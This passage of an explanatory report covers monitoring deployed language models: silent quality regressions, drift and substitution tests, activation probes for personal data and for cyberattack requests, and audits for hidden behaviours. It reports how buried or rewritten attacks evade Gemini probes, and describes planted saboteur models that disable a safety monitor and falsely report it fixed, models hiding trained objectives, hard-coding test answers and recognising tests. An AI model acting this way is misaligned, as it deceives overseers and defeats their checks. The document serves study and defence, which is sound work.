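The company also blames noisy evaluations, privacy rules that limited engineers' access to conversations, and symptoms that differed between platforms. It announced on its status page, in *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes on 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began. It has since switched to an exact method for finding the most probable words and added tests for unexpected characters. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the live service.

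### It happened again in 2026

Seven months later, users again noticed a decline before the company's tests detected it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces it to three changes in Claude Code. First, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it did tell users. Then a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Finally, a new hidden instruction limited the text between actions to 25 words. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from that instruction, but the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, and scores on one of them fell by 3%.

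This could have caused problems for a software team using Claude Code to write access rules, but not for a bank calling the same models directly, because the API was unaffected.

Some of the evidence was on users' own computers. InfoQ (2026) describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 saved sessions and found that Claude had shifted from researching code before editing it to editing first. Firms that keep such logs don't have to wait for the supplier's explanation, which can lack detail. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), about an incident on 27 October, named the model and three affected services but left out what had got worse, when the problem began and how many requests it affected.

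### Why testing the model alone isn't enough

At least four things can change behind the same interface.

- **The weights**, the numbers a model learned in training. The hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one in January 2026. It published the change, which Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, matched to a shift they had detected from outside.
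- **The serving software**, as in Anthropic's 2025 faults.
- **Hidden instructions**, such as the 25-word limit.
- **Retrieval sources.** If a supplier's search index returns last year's version of a regulation, the model may apply the old limit correctly and still clear a violation.

Different companies may control different parts of a compliance checker. Suppose a bank buys one from a software vendor, which reaches the model through a cloud service. The bank sees the verdict, the vendor sees the prompt, and the model's developer controls the weights. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), argue that audits usually examine either the model or the finished application, and so don't follow effects through the parts in between. An audit of the application may detect a failure without identifying which part caused it.

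They illustrate this with an invented workplace chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and another model writes a crisis response. A passing complaint becomes a formal report, and testing only the last model wouldn't explain why.

The paper offers no measurements, but Anthropic's figures support its argument. In August 2025, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. An auditor whose test requests all reached the right servers would have found nothing wrong. An auditor testing through Amazon's cloud service would probably have missed the problem too, because misrouting there peaked at 0.18% of requests, compared with 16% on Anthropic's own platform.

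An auditor should send test cases through the same route as real ones. The bank's contracts should let it record the retrieved documents, the full prompt, the model version and the raw answer as they pass between the companies. If a verdict changes, the auditor can then rerun the case, restoring one part at a time.

### Rerunning the same cases

The simplest way to detect a harmful change is to keep a fixed set of cases with known answers and rerun it on a schedule. Validating a model before launch can't detect later changes, and bank supervisors generally expect monitoring to continue after launch.

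Suppose the set contains 200 violations and 200 harmless cases. After a silent update, 18 violations that the checker used to flag are now cleared, and 4 that it used to clear are now flagged. McNemar's test uses only these 22 changed verdicts. If the update made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The statistic is

(18 − 4)² / (18 + 4) = 196 / 22 = 8.9.

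A value this large has about a 0.003 probability of occurring by chance, or roughly once in six years of weekly tests. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends an exact, one-sided version of the statistical test for detecting a decline. This version calculates the probability of 18 or more heads in 22 fair coin tosses, which is about 0.002.

The update also made the checker more lenient with harmless cases. It now clears 16 that it used to flag and flags 2 that it used to clear.

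| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, out of 200 | 180 | 166 |
| Harmless cases cleared, out of 200 | 170 | 184 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Recall | 90% | 83% |

Accuracy is the same, although missed violations have risen from 20 to 34. A paired test on all 400 cases wouldn't detect this change if it only compared right and wrong answers, because 20 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, so the statistic would be zero. The bank has to test the violations separately.

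The test set should also keep violations that the checker missed the first time. If it contains only violations that the checker flagged, unstable verdicts can change only from flagged to missed, and the test may signal a decline when the model hasn't changed. Some verdicts will change anyway because identical runs can disagree, and running the set several times before launch shows how many changes to expect. Weekly tests that raise an alarm at p < 0.05 will produce two or three false alarms a year, so an alarm should trigger a second run before anyone calls the supplier.

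Even a well-designed test set can miss an intermittent fault. When Anthropic was sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, one or two of 200 test violations would have gone there, and the model might still have judged them correctly. In the worst hour, about 32 would have gone there. Because follow-up requests tended to stay on one server, the bank should also spread its test cases over separate sessions and different times of day.

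LiveNerf, a public tracker, similarly puts the same 78 hard questions to Claude Opus 5.5 every day through Claude Code, alongside a control model. techtrenches.dev's *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* reports that the tracker had found no change by 23 October 2026. However, LiveNerf holds the amount of reasoning constant, so it would have missed the lowered default for reasoning in Claude Code. Its author has also found eight answers in the key that look wrong and 30 ambiguous questions, and repeats the analysis without them.

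### Testing whether it is still the same model

Other tests compare a service's outputs with its earlier outputs, or with those of a trusted copy, without needing correct answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each of roughly 25 prompts from both the service and a reference copy. They tested whether answers from the two sources differed more than answers from the same source. In simulations, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights. Among 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, the test found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

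Later studies found this test less reliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test usually had close to a 5% chance of detecting compression in smaller models, about the same as its false alarm rate. Differences in serving software alone could also affect the result.

A supplier may also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) tested this case by having a cheaper model answer 10% of 200 requests. An adapted version of the 2024 test never detected the substitution after the researchers set its threshold to tolerate legitimate differences in settings.

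Their own method scores how unlikely the advertised model would be to give each answer. It then adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, since an honest change in settings could cause one, and counts the answers that still look out of place. It detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, but never in one of the other three. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The method needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so a bank can't use it on Claude or GPT.

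For closed models, the bank can compare the service's current responses with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities of the first fragment of the reply. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the necessary probabilities.

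Chauvin and colleagues (2026) detect changes using only the text of a model's replies. They look for short prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first words, because a tiny change in the weights can make it favour one. They send five such prompts three times each. If the split is even, an unchanged model would give the same first word all three times for every prompt only about 0.1% of the time. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services.

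A bank can't use these trackers to determine whether misses have increased. They may raise an alarm after a harmless software update. They also won't detect an outdated search index, because the prompt never reaches the index. However, the trackers are cheap enough to run every hour, and an alarm can trigger an extra run of the fixed cases.

### When the measurement itself fails

The fixed cases can also stop working as a test, for example when someone changes a rule but leaves the old answers in the answer key. Bajaj treats such evaluation failures as a separate class in the August 2026 study of AI incidents. The study's 36 public incidents came from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and the press. Bajaj added 14 invented composites, based on anonymised company experience, to cover types of failure with few public examples.

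Evaluation failures make up 10% of the 50 incidents, the smallest share of the six classes. Safety and compliance failures account for 26%, as do failures where the model connects to other software. These shares include composite incidents. Among the real incidents alone, evaluation failures make up 14%, because all five are public cases. All five are silent by definition, and the median time to discover them was 30 days.

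Bajaj believes the 10% is a substantial undercount. A broken evaluation raises no alert, and people harmed by a wrong decision complain about the decision without knowing that a test should have caught it, so court records and regulatory filings rarely mention the test.

Anthropic's 2025 case involved both faulty servers and evaluations that missed the effects, so a list that gives each incident one class would record only one of these problems. The servers returned worse answers for weeks without reporting errors, which conflicts with Bajaj's view that ordinary error monitoring is enough to detect infrastructure failures promptly. None of the four public infrastructure failures in the study was silent.

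A firm can test whether its reruns would detect a change by occasionally sending the fixed cases to a weaker model, or by removing the rule from the prompt for one run. If no alarm goes off, the set is too small, its cases don't depend on the rule, or the alarm is broken.

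## Detecting personal data from a model's internal activity

A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can read the model's activations as well as its answers. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses activations to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, so that it can remove this data before other software processes the messages. If the check misses a customer's address, the failure is silent because the agent answers normally while the address ends up in systems that shouldn't hold it.

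Rakuten built the detector with Goodfire, which sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how the detector works.

### From a message to a masked address

1. The software splits the message into pieces of up to 128 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.
2. It runs each piece through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. This "sidecar" runs next to the model that answers the customer.
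3. It records the activations for each token at a middle layer of the sidecar, which gives 4,096 numbers per token.
4. A sparse autoencoder converts these into 32,768 numbers, nearly all of them zero.
5. A small classifier uses those numbers to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.
6. The software filters out the labelled tokens, for example by masking them or blocking the message.

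The optional fourth step uses a sparse autoencoder, which is meant to make the activations easier to use. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, and a concept can be spread over many activations. The autoencoder is a second network trained to convert the activations into a longer list of "features", only a few of which can be active at once, and then to rebuild the original activations from that list. Rebuilding them from so few features requires the network to pick up patterns that recur in the text. Some of these patterns match recognisable concepts, even though no one specifies the concepts in advance.

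The calculation is short:

features = TopK(W × activations)

W is a table of learned weights, and TopK keeps the largest results and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a model has only two activations, with values (4, 3), and the autoencoder has three features with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the activations by each feature's weights and adding the products gives 4, 3 and 5. If TopK keeps one result, the features are (0, 0, 5), and multiplying 5 by (0.8, 0.6) gives back (4, 3). If the third feature responds mainly to phone numbers, the classifier can easily use its value to detect them.

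Goodfire trained the autoencoder on ordinary English and Japanese web text. It trained the classifier on invented messages, because real customers' personal data was too sensitive to use.

### Real messages were harder than invented ones

Goodfire tested the detector on invented messages like those in training, on a mixture that included invented messages formatted more like real ones, and on real messages to Rakuten's agents. The real messages varied more in format and length and contained different proportions of each type of personal data.

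The main alternatives were probes that read the raw activations, attention probes (which learn how much weight to give each token), and DeBERTa, a smaller text model that Goodfire trained further for this task. All of them learned from invented messages. Of the probes, those using the autoencoder's features lost the least recall on real messages. The probes on raw activations lost much more, so testing only on invented messages would have made them look safer than they were.

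Rakuten's priority was to avoid misses, but the article shows recall only in charts. It gives the detector's F1 score as 96%, so recall could be anywhere from 92% to 100%, and so could precision. If customers sent 10,000 items of personal data a day, the detector might miss none of them or as many as 770.

Goodfire counted detections in two ways. An exact match has to begin and end at the right tokens, while a partial match only has to cover half of them. DeBERTa did as well as the autoencoder-based probe on exact matches and better on partial ones. Neither count quite measures the harm to a customer, because a partial match can leave the house number visible, and covering one extra comma is enough to rule out an exact match.

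So a smaller model that classified the text did at least as well. Goodfire's case for the probe is that a firm already running the sidecar can add another probe at almost no cost, without affecting the existing ones. The detector was also about 10 times cheaper than using GPT-5 Mini as a judge, and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy.

When Goodfire asked the same Llama model to find the personal data and write out its answer, the F1 score was only 51%. The activations therefore contained information missing from the model's answers, much as one model's internal scores could separate pairs of Devanagari names that its verdicts did not. But comparing the probe with the prompted model favours the probe, because only the probe had been trained for the task, using labelled examples. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning can also work.

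The result also provides little information about Rakuten's agent, because the probe uses the activations of a separate model. The probe can detect a phone number in a message, but it can't be used to explain what the agent does with that number.

### Whether the autoencoder was necessary

Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result and was also surprised by it. It acknowledges that most earlier studies found that probes on autoencoder features did no better than probes on raw activations, and that some found they did worse on unfamiliar data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published one of those studies in March 2025.

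In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but simpler methods such as linear probes worked better when the team already knew which concept it wanted to detect. Rakuten knew exactly what it wanted to detect, so by that reasoning the raw activations should have been enough.

Goodfire offers several possible reasons for the difference. The gap between its invented and real messages may have been larger than the gaps in earlier studies. Its autoencoder had eight times as many features as the model had activations, while most others had 32 times as many. It also labelled single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. Goodfire's results fit the language explanation, since the raw-activation probes did better on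 English-only data. However, that comparison used invented messages and a different autoencoder for each language setting. A firm with mostly English messages should probably try the simpler raw-activation probe first.

Another possible advantage of autoencoders is that a person can see which features the classifier uses. Goodfire says these features were easy to interpret but doesn't publish the evidence. Feature labels can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that researchers labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or text with no logical connection to religion. A feature labelled "phone number" could likewise respond to order numbers.

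### Google's probes and the buried request

The evidence for probes in general is better. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings when it added such probes to its Gemini models. The paper is also a company's account of its own system, but it reports many failures.

The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that receives the request. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probes add very little work, whereas Rakuten has to run an extra model. Running a probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge the same text.

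The largest failure occurred with long inputs. The researchers had trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attack requests hidden among computer code in prompts that could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

| Detector | Attacks missed in long inputs | Attacks missed when rewritten as narratives | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
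| Attention probe | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring passage | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 55.4% | 41.8% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

To explain the first row, suppose every token in an attack request scores +5, every token of ordinary code scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. A 100-token request on its own averages +5. If the attacker adds 900,000 tokens of code, the average falls to almost exactly −1 and the probe does not flag the prompt.

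The third probe avoids this by averaging scores over windows of ten tokens and using the highest average, so the buried request still scores +5. But a long input gives the probe hundreds of thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. A variant that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of ordinary long inputs. Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked, reducing its miss rate on those inputs to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute.

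The last column shows how a combined score can hide a failure. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, both when setting the thresholds and in the overall score, because attacks are rare and they almost never want to flag ordinary users. The attention probe therefore ranks above Flash-Lite, although it missed 88% of the attacks in long inputs. A firm that wants to keep personal data out of its systems would need very different weights.

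The researchers also combined the two kinds of detector in a cascade. When the probe passed the 8% of inputs with middling scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than for either detector alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error overlap, so the cascade may not be more accurate, but it is clearly cheaper. As with the cascade for sanctions names, an attack that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the more accurate detector.

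Attackers who adapt remain a problem. Despite its access to the activations, the chosen probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a narrative, twice as many as Flash missed when it judged the text.

### The case for looking inside

These probes do much the same job as a text classifier. The more ambitious argument for interpretability is that it could show why a model reached a verdict, and so whether its verdicts on untested cases can be trusted.

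Output tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter, so the company uses more limited tests and has to ask how well the results apply to other situations.

Suppose two loan checkers each flag all of 300 planted violations. One compares the borrower's debt with the limit in the policy, while the other responds to the apologetic tone account managers use when asking for an exception. Their recall is the same until the bank tells its staff to write in a neutral style, and then the second checker starts missing violations. A tool that showed what each verdict depended on could expose this weakness before the change.

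Nanda gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, but that perfect score would have been misleading on its own, because the model was also much better than earlier models at recognising that it was in a test. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts that resembled a test and those that resembled a real conversation, then subtracted it while the model ran. This seemed to suppress the recognition, so they could measure the model's behaviour again.

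Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 essay that people's lack of understanding of their own AI systems was "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He argued that researchers had a chance to fix this before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

Another reason has since become more pressing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, an auditor will learn less from reading a model's reasons for closing an alert.

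### Why it offers no guarantee

Nanda, who works on these methods, describes them as "not a silver bullet" and expects them to supplement other safety work. His team used to aim for a near-complete account of how a model works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team now focuses on specific problems where it can measure whether a method helps.

A tool that examines a model's internal activity can identify one cause of a verdict without ruling out others. In the loan example, evidence that the first checker compares the debt with the limit wouldn't prove that an apologetic tone never affects its verdicts. A probe can also score well without tracking what it is supposed to track. The compliance probe, for example, scored just as well when researchers removed the rule.

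The auditor can deal with this by turning the internal finding into an ordinary test. If a tool suggests that the second checker responds to tone, the auditor rewrites the same violations in neutral language and counts how many the checker now clears. This works even if the tool is often wrong, because a false lead only adds a few test cases. It also uses autoencoders for what Nanda found they do well.

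### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had tried more persistently than most to explain models' mechanisms completely, which has proved difficult. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that its interpretability team had shifted to research likely to help with safety within 18 months. Translating a model's activity into readable text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that do this. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

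*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do the translation. The method starts with two copies of the model. The first learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. A sparse autoencoder works on the same principle but uses features instead of sentences.

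The descriptions became more informative during training, but training doesn't directly reward them for being true. A description could get a detail wrong and still allow a good reconstruction. Dubach points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer the tool reads, so even a recurring theme needs independent confirmation before an auditor reports it.

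Some researchers are more hopeful about fully explaining a model's internal activity. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons in large models have one main function, and that people can study them directly without first untangling them with an autoencoder. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. TheZvi's *I Can See Everything*, which reviews the reactions, treats the work as an important advance but rejects the claim that interpretability is nearly solved.

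### Measuring what a personal-data filter misses

Whichever method a firm uses to find personal data, it still needs an independent check of how often that method misses some. As with sanctions names and loan files, it can plant known cases, in this instance by adding invented personal details to copies of real messages. To show a miss rate of at most about 1% for each of the four types of personal data in both English and Japanese, the firm would need 2,400 independent items, 300 for each type in each language, and the filter would have to catch them all.

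Some personal data may be harder for Rakuten's detector to catch. In Goodfire's evaluation, neighbouring pieces of text overlapped by 32 tokens, so an address longer than that could fall across a boundary and never appear whole in any piece. Customers may also write a phone number in words, or mention someone else's name in the middle of a complaint. The classifier has no category for bank account numbers or medical details, so it could let those through even with perfect recall in its four categories.

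As with the loan files, someone also has to read a random sample of the messages in which the filter found nothing. Some of these will contain personal data, so the privacy concern that kept real messages out of the training set applies to this review too. The firm could limit the review to a few authorised employees who record the type and format of each missed item but not the item itself. They could then invent examples in the same format and add some to the training data and others to the next test.

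## Searching models for hidden behaviour

Some faults appear only when a prompt mentions a particular subject, so a random sample of ordinary cases may never reveal them. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes such a fault in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The share of insecure programs it wrote rose from 19% when the prompt contained no sensitive subject to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location had nothing to do with the programming task.

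CrowdStrike, a US security company, ran the published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API can't explain the difference. It gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 different wordings of the prompt, and ran every combination five times. Another language model judged whether the code was secure. It was 91% accurate on the 85 programs that a person had also scored.

Each wording produced 250 programs, so the two rates mean about 48 and 68 insecure programs. A gap that large between two wordings would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so testing 121 wordings would probably produce a few such gaps. The pattern across wordings is better evidence than the highest rate, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up test, the model built a website for a Uyghur group and left the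 administrator's page open to anyone. The site had severe flaws every time the test was repeated, while the model's websites for a football fan club had milder ones.

CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate these groups with something bad. The association could then have affected unrelated work. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour far outside it. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the program in detail, which fits this explanation.

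### Why ordinary tests miss a narrow fault

If 1% of a software firm's prompts mentioned Tibet, its overall share of insecure programs would rise from 19% to 19.08%, too small a change for any monitor to detect. Even an auditor who suspected that the word affected the code would need just over 400 programs from prompts that mention Tibet, and as many from prompts that don't, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

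A much stronger fault can also go unnoticed if it affects few cases. Suppose a loan checker clears every application from one broker, who submits one in every 2,000 applications. If a bank plants violations in 300 randomly chosen applications, there is an 86% chance that none come from that broker. The checker may then catch all 300, and the bank could correctly use the rule of three to put the overall miss rate below about 1%, even though the checker misses every violation from that broker. A coding model that omits the same access check in nearly every program is easier to catch, because one well-designed test will usually expose it.

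### Planting a fault to test the auditors

Nobody has a full list of the hidden behaviours in real models, so nobody can count how many an audit missed. Researchers therefore train a chosen behaviour into a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. The share of searches that find the behaviour is the audit's recall. This is like planting violations in loan files, except that it tests the auditors instead of the loan checker. The auditors should also receive some models with no planted behaviour, just as the loan checker should receive some unaltered files.

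Anthropic published an early example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in March 2025. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, which score another model's answers during training. These preferences included liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the preferences without admitting it.

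Four teams searched for the hidden objective, and three found it. Those three could inspect the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers. The training data was especially useful because it contained the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier successful audits of this model depended crucially on access to that data.

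### AuditBench

People can't repeat such a search once they know the answer, and one model isn't enough to compare auditing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an automated investigator and built 56 models for it to examine, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model always flatters the user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

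The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of discouraging the model from revealing it. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models readily revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers collected those answers, had another model remove the revealing parts, and trained the models on the edited versions. For half the models, the training also penalised the original answers, which made those models less likely to reveal the behaviour.

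The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end of each search it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a grading model checked whether any was right. The researchers ran 16 searches for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Uses activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
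| None | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, many prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, many prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Model must start its answer with given words, many prompts | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

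The three best tools use a helper model to write a varied set of prompts, run them all and return the results. None of the three uses activations. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than chatting with the model being tested.

These success rates are generous, because a search counts as successful even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. An auditor with ten guesses about a real model would have to work out which of them, if any, was true.

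One behaviour closely resembles the fault in the hypothetical loan checker. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this by chatting, and no tool that used activations helped. But when the model was made to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. With that condition to test, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 searches on the models without the extra penalty for confessing.

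### Why useful evidence did not always help

Some tools produced accurate clues without improving the investigator's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their search records suggest three causes.

The investigator often left a good tool unused. It never gave the model raw text to continue in two-thirds of the searches where it could. Tools could also distract it. With Petri's reports, it asked the model about a third as many questions as without them, and in half of these searches it used the questions to test ideas from the reports. With the reports, it found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 searches, compared with 60 when it had no extra tool, but it found a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in 41 of 64, up from 17. Steering toward honesty made some models report faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue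 false leads.

The third difficulty was turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have understood the hint, so this difficulty may lessen as agents improve.

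The training method affected success as much as the tool did. Average success across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents without a penalty for confessing, but 22.2% for models that had learned it from conversations with the penalty. On this second group, which was the hardest, no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool scored 58.0% overall, with more than 80% on models trained on documents and about 31% on those trained on conversations.

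Tools that use activations followed the same pattern, raising the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowering it by almost four percentage points on those trained with the penalty. An auditor who had tried them only on the easiest models would have overestimated how much they help.

### Three saboteurs among five models

Companies also need to know whether their own pre-release audits work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of Anthropic's audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The saboteurs hadn't learned to evade audits. In one test, a saboteur was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor. It switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reported that the service was fixed, which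 would have left the monitor running without errors and finding nothing.

An automated agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to examine the results, and classified all five models correctly. He estimated a probability above 97% that each of the three saboteurs was sabotaging the company, and below 50% for each of the other two models.

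The automated agent found only one saboteur by itself. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it left these examples out of its final report on the other two models. Those two models' average scores were no worse than those of the innocent models, which also behaved erratically. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An auditor who receives only averages and a summary should therefore ask for the worst individual cases.

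The test was small, and the sabotaging models were fairly easy to catch because they sometimes did obvious damage. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model to be much harder to catch if its sabotage looks like ordinary mistakes. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance on many tasks with what it should be capable of, and the researchers haven't seen their automated agents do this well.

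### Reading activations during a real audit

Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences, have helped audit models that nobody had sabotaged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic used them on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

Early versions of that model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The translated activations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, on little evidence. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

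In another test, the model had to use a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result, and a separate method for tracing the computation supported this. The model was right in this case, but a loan checker that did the same could replace a correctly calculated debt ratio with its own guess. A bank could catch that by comparing the tool's log with the figure in the verdict, without seeing any activations.

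The translations also showed signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. In 10 of 16 evaluations, this awareness appeared in more than 5% of conversations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. For comparison, the method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. As with Claude Sonnet 4.5, such awareness can make good test results misleading.

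Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also re-examined the model from the 2025 audit. Automated agents given the translations could identify the model's hidden objective without access to the training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed.

The computation required limits how widely auditors can use the method. Describing the activations at a single token takes about 500 tokens of text, so covering every token becomes impractical in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. The researchers also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, including the trigger for a hidden behaviour. The method might then miss the same kind of fault that ordinary tests miss.

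### How much an unsuccessful search proves

Results with planted behaviours may not apply to natural ones. Planted behaviours could be easier to find, because training a model on one narrow habit leaves clear traces in its activations, while a natural fault may come from many parts of the training data and have no single description. Planted behaviours could also be harder to find, since researchers often train the model to deny them. DeepSeek's model was probably not trained to hide its insecure code, and CrowdStrike found the pattern by comparing outputs, though it admits that political subjects were fairly easy to guess.

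There is some evidence that real audits miss natural faults. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed, and concluded that similar behaviour might remain undetected. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found no cases of three other Anthropic models sabotaging research, but cautioned that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that sabotages work only when confident of success.

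The AuditBench rates give a rough idea of how much a clean result should reassure an auditor. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance to

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5%.

If it finds 22%, as in the hardest group, the chance falls only to 8%. The auditor rarely knows which rate applies to the model being audited.

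### What outside evaluators can see

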